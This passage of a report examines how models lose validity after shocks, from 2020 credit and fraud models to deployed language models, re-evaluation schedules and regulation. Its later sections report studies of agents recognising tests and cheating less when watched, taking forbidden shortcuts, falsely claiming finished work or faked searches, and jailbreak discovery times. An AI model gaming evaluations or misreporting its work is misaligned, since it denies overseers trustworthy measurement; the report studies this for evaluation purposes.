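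The split depends on which inputs the lender records. If the self-employed group now includes more restaurant owners, but the lender doesn't record occupation, the method will count this as a change in the relation.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for credit scores, based on the KS statistic, which measures how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers. The lender first checks whether a fall in KS could be due to chance. If its limit is a 10% fall and the estimated range is 4% to 25%, the fall is real but the lender can't be sure that it exceeds the limit, so it monitors more often. If the whole range exceeds the limit, the lender adjusts for changes in its mix of products and then for changes in applicants. It treats the remaining fall as a sign that the model itself has deteriorated.

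When lenders tightened their criteria in spring 2020, this procedure could have kept them from blaming the model for a change in their own policy. Wang tested it only on simulated data. Any change the lender didn't record also ends up in the remainder, so a large remainder doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

### Brazilian credit records

The two kinds of change diverged in real credit data from the start of the pandemic. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) analysed monthly records of a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020. The outcome was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. The analysis used a random 20,000 records from each month and the five inputs that mattered most to a credit model, including how punctually people paid their card bills.

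They measured change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It has a convenient property:

total shift = shift in inputs + shift in the relation

To estimate the total shift, the researchers trained a model to tell which period a record came from, using both inputs and outcomes. They repeated this with the inputs alone and subtracted the result from the total to get the shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, if the total is 0.10 and the inputs account for 0.07, the relation accounts for 0.03.

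The inputs had been drifting steadily from their starting point since August 2019, months before the pandemic. From February 2020, the gap between the total shift and the shift in inputs widened, so a larger share of the total came from changes in the outcomes and their relation to the inputs. Most of the outcomes for February's records occurred after the crisis began.

A lender that monitored only the inputs would have seen a trend that began months too early for the pandemic to have caused it. To see the gap appear, it would have needed the outcomes for February's records, which weren't complete until about the end of May. The lender therefore couldn't have made the diagnosis until it had been lending in the crisis for more than two months.

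Maia Polo and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that the gap came from banks' efforts to help customers, such as longer payment periods and lower interest rates. They measured how much the data changed, not how much accuracy a model lost. For example, if relief had halved everyone's risk of falling behind, the relation would have shifted considerably, but a credit score would still have ranked people in the same order.

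### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy before the outcomes arrive. One uses the model's own probabilities. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default and predicts that all of them will repay, it should be wrong about 50 of them, so its estimated accuracy is 95%. If the true risk rises to 10%, its accuracy falls to 90%, but the estimate stays at 95% because the model's probabilities haven't changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that this method typically overestimates performance under concept drift.

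Importance weighting gives more weight to the old cases with known outcomes that most resemble the new cases. In the example of employees and self-employed people, it would apply the old error rates of 5% and 20% to the new equal mix and estimate an error of 12.5%. The true error was 19%, so the estimate captures less than half of the rise. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that P(y | x) stays the same. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states more broadly that such estimates are feasible only with additional assumptions.

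Methods such as importance weighting would probably have overestimated how well credit models performed in 2020. Among British peer-to-peer borrowers, for example, heavy use of existing credit temporarily stopped predicting default, but importance weighting would still have applied the pre-pandemic relationship between the two.

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) follows a gradual shift in small steps, matching each period's cases to those of the period before. The shift in March 2020 was sudden, but the method also measures its own uncertainty and selects a few cases for people to label, which would still be useful. A fraud team could have investigators check the selected payments within days. A lender couldn't, because nobody can find out early whether a borrower will repay.

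PRODEM, the method in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, trains a second model to predict when a fraud model is getting worse. That second model is also trained on past data, so it may miss new kinds of failure. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, PRODEM works in monthly steps, which would have been slow for a shift that took days.

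### Alert and approval rates

A bank knows immediately how many payments its fraud model flags. The model in the earlier example flags 420 of 100,000 payments, 120 of them fraudulent. If the bank handles 100,000 payments a day, the model flags about 18 an hour. When the share of honest payments that it flags rises from 0.3% to 1%, the total rises to about 47 an hour. Chance would normally move the hourly count by only about four, so one hour of data is enough to detect the change.

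A higher count could mean more fraud or more false alarms, and FICO's analysts faced this question in 2020. Investigators can help to answer it quickly. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) explain in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* that investigators have time to check only a few alerts, but that these checks give the first confirmed outcomes. In the example, 50 checked alerts would normally include about 14 real frauds, but only five or six after the change. A bank could see this drop in a day or two.

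Approval rates are harder to interpret because lenders change them on purpose. If rising credit scores add 30 approvals per 1,000 applicants and a stricter cut-off removes 30, the approval rate doesn't change. In 2020 scores rose while many lenders became more cautious, so the two effects could have cancelled out. A lender can separate them by calculating how many applicants would have passed under the old cut-off.

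### Events outside the data

News of an event can arrive before the shift itself. Italy locked down before France, which made the Italian correction to French load forecasts possible. Adding just the date of the French lockdown greatly improved one version of the researchers' filter. Amazon searches for COVID-19 products, which peaked first in Italy, gave an even earlier sign.

American lenders had a similar warning about their own data, because the CARES Act's reporting rule was public from 27 March. They could have marked their repayment records as unreliable before the April payments were due, when no statistical test would have found a problem.

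But knowing that an event has happened is not enough to predict the size of its effect, or even the direction. A lender that had raised its default forecasts in line with unemployment would have predicted far too many recorded defaults.

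## What is known about language models and agents after release

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to work through a task in many steps. Both resemble the models of 2020. Training sets their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, so they are frozen between updates, like the French load forecaster. Developers also test them on questions and tasks from the past, while users can change what they ask within days.

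The differences are at least as important. The airline's pricing model made one kind of prediction, so when that failed the whole model was useless. A language model has many skills, and most events affect only a few of them, so a single time to loss for the whole model would mean little. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's questions are about travel rules, the rules change overnight, and its accuracy on those questions falls from 90% to 30%. Its overall accuracy drops by only 1.2 percentage points, even though it now gets most questions about travel rules wrong.

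A language model can also receive new information during use, through a web search or a document the user supplies. The French load model got some of the same benefit from the previous day's demand.

A language model's output is harder to check than an electricity demand forecast, which can be compared with meter readings. No equivalent measurement exists for a summary or a piece of advice. Companies often use a second language model to grade a sample of the replies, but the grader also makes mistakes.

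Providers also replace their language models often, whereas a bank may keep one credit scorecard for years. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series that were in use between August 2025 and March 2026.

### Four ways a result can lapse

An evaluation result that was right on release day can stop being right for four different reasons.

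| What changes | Example | Do the weights change? | Who can notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | A new law makes a correct answer wrong | No | Anyone who follows the news |
| Users or attackers | People start giving a chatbot long coding tasks, or someone finds a way round its safety rules | No | The provider, from its logs, or the attacker |
| The system around the model | An engineer edits the chatbot's standing instructions or gives it a new tool | No | Whoever made the change |
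| The model | The provider puts a new version behind the same name | Yes | The provider |

Only a change in the world is the same kind of shift as the one in March 2020. Shoppers and borrowers also behaved differently that spring, but they did so because one outside event affected all of them at once.

### Questions about events after training

A language model's training data end at a cut-off date, so the simplest way to look for ageing is to sort test questions by the date of the events they cover. *TiEBe* (2025) did this for notable events around the world. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, roughly where the models' training data ended. Most models also refused to answer more often, which is a milder failure than giving a wrong answer but isn't an option for a load forecaster.

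*LLMLagBench* (2025) uses the same effect to estimate when a model's knowledge ends. It detects abrupt changes in accuracy across 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out.

Other tests found a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which takes its questions from the daily news, accuracy fell smoothly over time. *NeoQA* (2025) tested models on 2,208 news-quiz questions from June 2022 to September 2024 and reports a steady decline when they had to answer from memory, though differences between the quizzes may explain part of it. One reason for a gradual decline is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so training data contain less about events shortly before the data end. Data that end in December 2023 include three years of articles about an election in late 2020, but only a few weeks of coverage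 of one in November 2023.

Whether language models appear to do worse on material published after their training cut-off can depend on the form of the question. *Test of Time* (2025) tested models on two kinds of question made from the same research papers. The first kind asked them to fill in important terms blanked out of the abstracts, and accuracy was visibly lower for papers published after the cut-off. The second kind consisted of problems, written by a language model, that take several steps to solve, and accuracy on those did not fall. A likely explanation is that having seen an abstract helps a model fill in the blanks, while multi-step problems mostly test reasoning.

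These results differ from the decay seen in 2020, when the French model performed the same task worse in March than in February. In a benchmark split by date, the later questions are about different events, and a model that could correctly answer who won an election in 2018 still can. How much the gap between earlier and later questions matters to users depends on how many of their questions are about recent events.

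Search helps, but not completely. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, giving the models relevant news articles reduced the decline and still left a strong one.

Further training on newer text helps a little too. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested six small open models on events that happened after the newest text in their training data. The extra training raised the scores of five models. Across all six, the average gain was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, from original scores between 0.46 and 0.53. Retraining can't supply facts about events that no training text describes, much as rebuilding the mortgage score on pandemic data hardly improved it.

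### No measured equivalent of March 2020

None of these studies follows a deployed language model through a sudden outside shock. To match the French electricity test, researchers would have to give one unchanged system the same kinds of task every day before and after an event such as an outbreak or a market crash, and know the right answers each day. Williams and colleagues list world events among the things that could change what people ask, but don't measure the effect of any.

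*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites studies in which clinical prediction models performed considerably worse when nobody recalibrated them. Those are conventional predictive models, closer to the Michigan infection model than to a chatbot that answers patients' questions, so the studies don't show how language models perform after release.

The 2020 estimate of "a few days" therefore applies to language models only by analogy, and it could be too long or too short. A chatbot without search would be wrong about a new lockdown rule as soon as the rule took effect. One with search could be right within the hour, if reliable pages already described the rule and the model used them. A chatbot's skill at translation or arithmetic would probably not change.

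### Changing users and attackers

The evidence is better on what happens when people use a chatbot differently. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection dating from April 2023 to May 2024. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had five recent OpenAI models write a new one. A grader model checked the new replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as inventing facts or helping with violence. The researchers compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

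Although the conversations were two to three years old, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. If a model misbehaved in 30 of every 100,000 conversations, a typical prediction would be between 10 and 90. The real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so even these imprecise predictions can separate common failures from rare ones.

For six kinds of failure linked to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. WildChat is mostly short chats, with little of the long, tool-based work people now give these systems. Old conversations were therefore still a fair guide to familiar uses, but not to new ones.

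The two sets of conversations differ in more than age. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats, and they may ask different things from ordinary customers. The factor of three therefore can't be attributed to the passage of two or three years alone.

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of changes in conversations over a shorter period. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by having it continue conversations people had held with GPT-5.2, then repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4's own conversations. The difference between the two results comes from the conversations alone, because the model and the test set-up were the same. That difference would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5 for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked.

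For the typical category, the rate also varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Changes in users may have caused this variation, but OpenAI also edited the models' instructions during those months. Whatever the cause, a test on one week's conversations could give a misleading rate even if the model never changed.

People who attack language models, like fraudsters, modify an attack until it works. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, hires specialists to look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen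 from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. If a developer's testers find nothing in one hour and stop, their result may no longer hold once an attacker spends several hours trying.

### Changes to the system around the model

People rarely use a language model on its own. The operator of a chatbot adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and may add filters, tools and a store of documents. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that changes to prompts or documents can alter behaviour without any visible change in the product's code.

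Three times in 2025, a modified system prompt for the chatbot Grok reached users of the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). A test of Grok's weights from the week before would have been little help in predicting what users saw.

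*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT behaves on its ordinary website and through the API, the connection that programs use and that most researchers test. In both settings, a language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

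GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference and behaved somewhat worse on the website. The researchers assumed that the weights were the same because OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as the models behind the website, but they couldn't check this. The exact ratios are uncertain, since there were only 14 conversations for each combination. But the error ran in opposite directions for the two models, so a tester couldn't correct API results by a fixed amount.

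The largest forecasting error in the work of Williams and colleagues involved GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers suspect that such errors arose mostly because the software that generated the test replies differed from the software that served real users.

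### When the provider replaces the model

In the best-known study of a changing chatbot, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly different versions. The study therefore shows that a test of one version may not apply to the next, not that a fixed model gets worse with time.

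*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers put the same questions to the same version twice, its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. These figures are a useful baseline. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a 100-question test repeated a month later is likely to produce a few different answers even if nothing has changed.

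*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database task passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure, but this was a single failure in a small manual trial, so chance is at least as good an explanation. The paper's comparison of successive Claude versions is more informative. Some newer versions broke output format requirements, which can stop a program that depends on the format even when the content is correct.

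Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with results for the same 14 opening prompts from mid-August. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but about ten times as much helpful as harmful behaviour in October, a change far too large to be chance. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which makes it unlikely that the test itself had changed.

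The name of the GPT-5 endpoint, the address to which programs send requests, ended in "latest", and OpenAI can point such a name to an updated model. So OpenAI probably replaced the model, and the change was welcome, but the August result was still out of date within two months. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that attention to safety benchmarks is "practically for naught" because the deployed model can differ from the tested one the next day, but one endpoint is too little evidence for that.

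Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes on a much larger scale, checking 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Their method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. The endpoints also return the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares the average of 24 hourly readings with the average of the next 24. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents.

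The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an application that relied on one endpoint would have a 58% chance of at least one change within a year. The provider Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate, OpenAI would have had about six, so chance is unlikely to explain why it had none. The paper's example of an OpenAI endpoint has a fixed date in its name, unlike the "latest" endpoint that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

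Like the population stability index, these figures show that something changed but not whether the answers got worse. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial relabelling of tokens. The method also works only where a provider reveals the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

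### Tests that models recognise

It is doubtful that evaluations of language models are accurate even on the day of release, because some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This report has so far assumed that evaluations are accurate at release.

In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of new models before release. One of these tests was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of cases in that test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

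If an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, an evaluation can be wrong from the start rather than lose validity over time. Suppose an agent cheats on 5% of the tasks it thinks are tests and on 20% of real tasks. The developer measures 5% before release, and 5% again a month and a year later. Time to loss has no meaning here because the result was never valid, and testing more often would only repeat the error.

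Conventional models can also perform worse from the start than they did in testing, as the Indian two-wheeler loan model did. The difference in that case came from the applicants, because a scorecard gives the same applicant the same score in a test as in a bank. With a language model, the test itself can change the behaviour it measures.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 27% of cases in tests for scheming, and in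 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks.

Awareness of being evaluated also does not necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tasks were long, and in each the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

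*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which another Claude model, Fable 5.2, was given a task that tempts it to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The sentence revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

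The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. If that difference holds up, a testing method can stop working from one model to the next even though no individual result has lost validity. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within just a few months.

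Developers can't correct a test score for evaluation awareness unless they know how much it changes the score and in which direction. Anthropic reported signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Hsu and Arnesen's results support this objection, because the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use, and they did worse in the tests. Developers therefore can't assume that recognising a test improves a model's score.

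More realistic tests are one remedy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simulated coding work inside an AI company, and the models could barely distinguish the transcripts from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations built by Williams and colleagues as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

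Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools' responses and a second try to pick the real transcript from a pair. At first, the second model chose the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time. When the first model had access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

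Simulations that replay past conversations are realistic, but that is a weakness when conditions change suddenly. A simulation built from February 2020 conversations would have seemed entirely real but contained no questions about lockdown.

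## When to re-evaluate a deployed AI system

An operator can re-evaluate a system on fixed dates, in response to triggers, or continuously on a small sample of real cases. Fixed dates are the easiest to plan and audit. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a new test, such as a new law or a doubling in one type of query. Triggers lead to a new test sooner than a schedule does, but only for events that somebody anticipated. Continuous measurement requires less foresight, but people have to check the sampled cases every day, even in years when nothing happens.

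### How long a schedule takes to find a shock

If a shock is equally likely at any time, the next scheduled review comes half a review interval later on average, which is six months for annual reviews and about six weeks for quarterly ones. The demand models that failed in 2020 did so within days or a few weeks. The chance that a review falls in the three weeks after a shock is 6% (3 in 52) if reviews are annual and 23% if they are quarterly. A company that completed its annual review in January 2020 would not have done another until January 2021.

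The review also needs outcomes from after the shock. If outcomes take a time L to arrive, the first useful review is the first one held at least L after the shock, so

average time to detection = L + T/2.

| Review interval | Outcomes known after one day | Outcomes known after twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 18 months |
| Quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 13.5 months |
| Monthly | 16 days | 12.5 months |
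| Daily | 1.5 days | 12 months |

For a demand forecast, replacing yearly reviews with daily ones cuts the average wait from six months to a day and a half. For a model that predicts default over twelve months, the same change only cuts the wait from eighteen months to about a year, which is the minimum under any schedule. An operator should therefore measure outcomes continuously when L, the delay before outcomes are known, is short, but when L is long it needs signals that don't depend on outcomes and a safe way to act on them before it knows whether the model is wrong.

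### Matching the policy to the label delay

Demand models are easy to evaluate continuously, because a program can calculate the previous day's error and its direction every morning. Fraud teams can do nearly as well by counting alerts and having investigators check some of them.

Lenders can sometimes shorten the delay by tracking a signal that appears sooner than default. *Leadership's role in fixing the analytics models that COVID-19 broke* (Burkhardt, Fernandez Naveira and colleagues, 2020), a McKinsey article, describes a North American bank that had relied on traditional credit scores. During the pandemic, the bank began to search its customers' current accounts for unemployment payments and missing salary deposits. A missing salary shows up within a month, long before a default. But this signal can mislead, since many people who lost their wages in 2020 received enough aid to keep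 paying.

Otherwise a lender has to rely on outside events and changes in its applicants. These signals can't show that the model is wrong, so the response should be cheap and easy to reverse. A lender might reduce the largest loan it approves automatically, limit the number of loans per week, or send some applications to staff. Wang suggests temporary volume limits and separate cut-offs for new types of business with no past results.

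The lender should write these fallback rules, and train staff to apply them, before it needs them. In 2020, FICO's higher threshold and Amex's manual overrides were available long before a rebuilt model could have been.

With a language model, the label delay depends partly on how much the operator spends on review, because a reviewer can check a piece of advice on the day the model gives it. Checking 50 replies a day takes about four hours at five minutes each. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the operator needs about 320 replies to have a 90% chance of noticing, with a 1% risk of a false alarm. At 50 replies a day, collecting that sample takes less than a week.

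A random sample is poor at finding failures on small topics. In the earlier example of a chatbot and travel rules, accuracy fell from 90% to 30% on 2% of the questions. If accuracy stayed at 90% on everything else, detecting the overall drop of 1.2 points would take about 8,400 replies, or more than five months at 50 a day. Sampling the topic separately takes only ten replies. An alarm set to go off when five or more of the ten are wrong would catch the failure 95% of the time and give a false alarm in about 0.2% of batches. Operators should therefore sample by topic, and take more replies from topics where mistakes do the most harm.

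A slow schedule, such as an annual review, is still worth keeping alongside the other two. It can find gradual decline that never sets off an alarm, and reviewers can also use it to remove triggers that no longer make sense.

### What the new test has to contain

An operator learns almost nothing by running the old test again, because a frozen model gives the same answers to the same cases, apart from some random variation in a language model's text. In April 2020, a bank that re-ran the 2018–2019 test of Breeden's older mortgage score would have got the same Gini as before, however badly the score ranked new loans.

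The new test therefore needs cases from after the shift, run through the system customers use, with its current instructions and tools. If the outcomes aren't known yet, expert judgments can substitute for them. A lender could ask experienced staff to assess 100 recent applications without seeing the model's decisions, then study the cases where the staff and the model disagree. This can reveal, for example, that the model treats a furloughed waiter as a safe borrower because his last three payslips look normal, but it can't measure the default rate.

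The testers also have to check whether the outcome still means the same thing. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 20 have stopped paying without permission and 60 have an agreed pause. The default rate is 2% if paused loans count as current and 8% if they count as late. In 2020, American credit reports used the first definition for many loans, while the mortgage data in Breeden's test seem to have used something closer to the second. A lender that can't tell which definition is better should calculate the model's score under both. If the two scores lead to different decisions, the lender doesn't yet know how well the model works.

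Stress tests on imagined shocks are the only part of a re-evaluation that an operator can do before a shock occurs. Burkhardt and colleagues describe an energy company whose models assumed that the price of a barrel of oil could never fall below zero. When it did in 2020, the company struggled with its trading decisions. Testing the models with a price of minus one dollar would have exposed the problem in minutes. A grid operator could give its load-forecasting model a month of weekdays with demand like a Saturday's and measure how quickly the forecasts adapt.

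Stress tests are better at finding where a model fails than at predicting how badly it will fail, because even a test that assumed the correct unemployment figure would have predicted the wrong number of recorded defaults in 2020.

Finally, the test should include at least one alternative, such as a simpler model or one built on newer data. A bank that saw only the drop in performance of Breeden's older mortgage score might have replaced it, even though a new one performed hardly any better.

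### A loan-advice agent in a payment moratorium

A hypothetical bank uses an agent that answers borrowers' questions and can submit changes to their payment plans. The agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, 300 of them about missed payments. Before release, it answered 940 of 1,000 test questions correctly.

At 2 pm on a Thursday, the government announces that borrowers may skip loan payments for six months starting Monday, and that lenders must not report the skipped payments as missed. One of the bank's triggers for re-evaluation is any official announcement about loan repayments. The compliance officer on duty sees the news at 2:30 pm, when the bank's own data still look normal.

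By 4 pm an engineer has switched the agent to a restricted mode that the bank built and tested before launch. The agent can still give balances and due dates, but it can no longer submit changes. It answers questions about missed payments only with a short text that the bank's lawyers have approved, then offers a call from a member of staff.

On Friday there are 4,000 conversations, and 1,800 of them concern the moratorium. The bank has twelve trained advisers who can each make 45 calls a day, or 540 in total, so they first call people with a payment due in the next week. Falling back to human review works only if there are enough staff, and a shock usually increases both the number of cases and the share that the bank needs to review.

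The lawyers add the new rules to the agent's documents, and staff review the old test. They find 90 questions whose model answers are now wrong, such as one stating that a skipped payment will damage the customer's credit record. The unmodified agent's answers had matched 85 of these 90. If the bank repeated the old test, the unmodified agent would again score 940, while an updated agent that gave the new, right answers to those 85 questions would score 855. With corrected model answers, the unmodified agent would score 855 and the updated agent 940.

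Staff also write 200 new cases based on questions customers have asked since Thursday. The updated agent gets 176 right, or 88%, below the bank's 95% minimum. Many of the mistakes involve business loans, which the moratorium doesn't cover. The engineers fix the agent's instructions and test it on 300 more new cases, because they have seen the first 200 and may have tailored the fix to them. It gets 291 right, or 97%, with a margin of error of about two points.

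The last part of the test has 40 imagined developments. In some, a customer claims the government has extended the moratorium to a year. The agent should reply that it can't confirm this, but in six cases it accepts the claim.

**Return to use.** On the following Wednesday the bank lets the agent answer questions about the moratorium again. Because of the six failures, the agent still can't submit changes, and staff check 50 of its replies a day. The bank restores the tool for submitting changes three weeks later, after the agent passes another test. The bank also schedules a new test for two weeks before the moratorium ends, because the corrected answers will be wrong once it does.

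The bank restricted the agent two hours after the announcement. On average, a quarterly review would have started about six weeks after the announcement. This is an easy case for triggers, however, because a moratorium is public and has a date. If a large local employer quietly cut everyone's hours, the bank would have to detect the change from its customers' questions or its daily sample.

### Rules and company policies in December 2026

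American bank regulators used to tell banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". The wording comes from their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, as quoted in ContrarianAI's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12*. Wang writes that banks also had to assess whether changes in products or market conditions called for recalibrating or rebuilding a model.

The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, which sets no interval for validation. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose, its data and how often it changes. Monitoring should account for changes in clients, market conditions and the relevance of the data. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation is finished, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. This resembles the restricted mode in the example.

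The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that they also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover the loan-advice agent. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators planned to ask for information about such systems.

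The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring continuous measurement. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the law (Future of Life Institute, *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*). Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), but an agent that only explains payment rules probably doesn't.

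Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, these requirements will not apply to credit models until 2 December 2027. The European Commission was due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, three months before lenders need it.

The amended Act also has a large gap for models that don't change after deployment. It covers most high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank could put a credit model into service in 2026, leave it unchanged, and remain outside these rules even if a shock like that of 2020 made the model useless.

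A separate, voluntary EU code of practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The legal duties behind the code are binding, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

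Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, based for example on time, training compute or the number of users with access. They review their whole safety framework every twelve months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident or a much less effective safeguard gives them reason to think the framework no longer works. When they release a model, they must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for its safety would no longer hold. If a developer takes this requirement seriously, those conditions can serve as its list of re-evaluation triggers.

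Developers also have to update the safety report on their most capable models every six months. They may skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. An unmodified model meets that condition however much the conditions it is used in have changed. But developers must also monitor a model after release to find out whether its report needs updating, which makes this gap less serious.

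In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance on planned changes to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks involved. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The process begins when a manufacturer wants to change the device, so a change in the patients does not trigger it.

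Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the AI company to publishing a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the regular reports go further than the system cards published with new models, because they assess the overall level of risk.

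Under Anthropic's policy, no outside event automatically requires a new report. However, the company says it continually looks for new ways to get around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, using its own testers, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and intelligence about attackers. For that risk, attackers' methods are the outside condition most likely to change.

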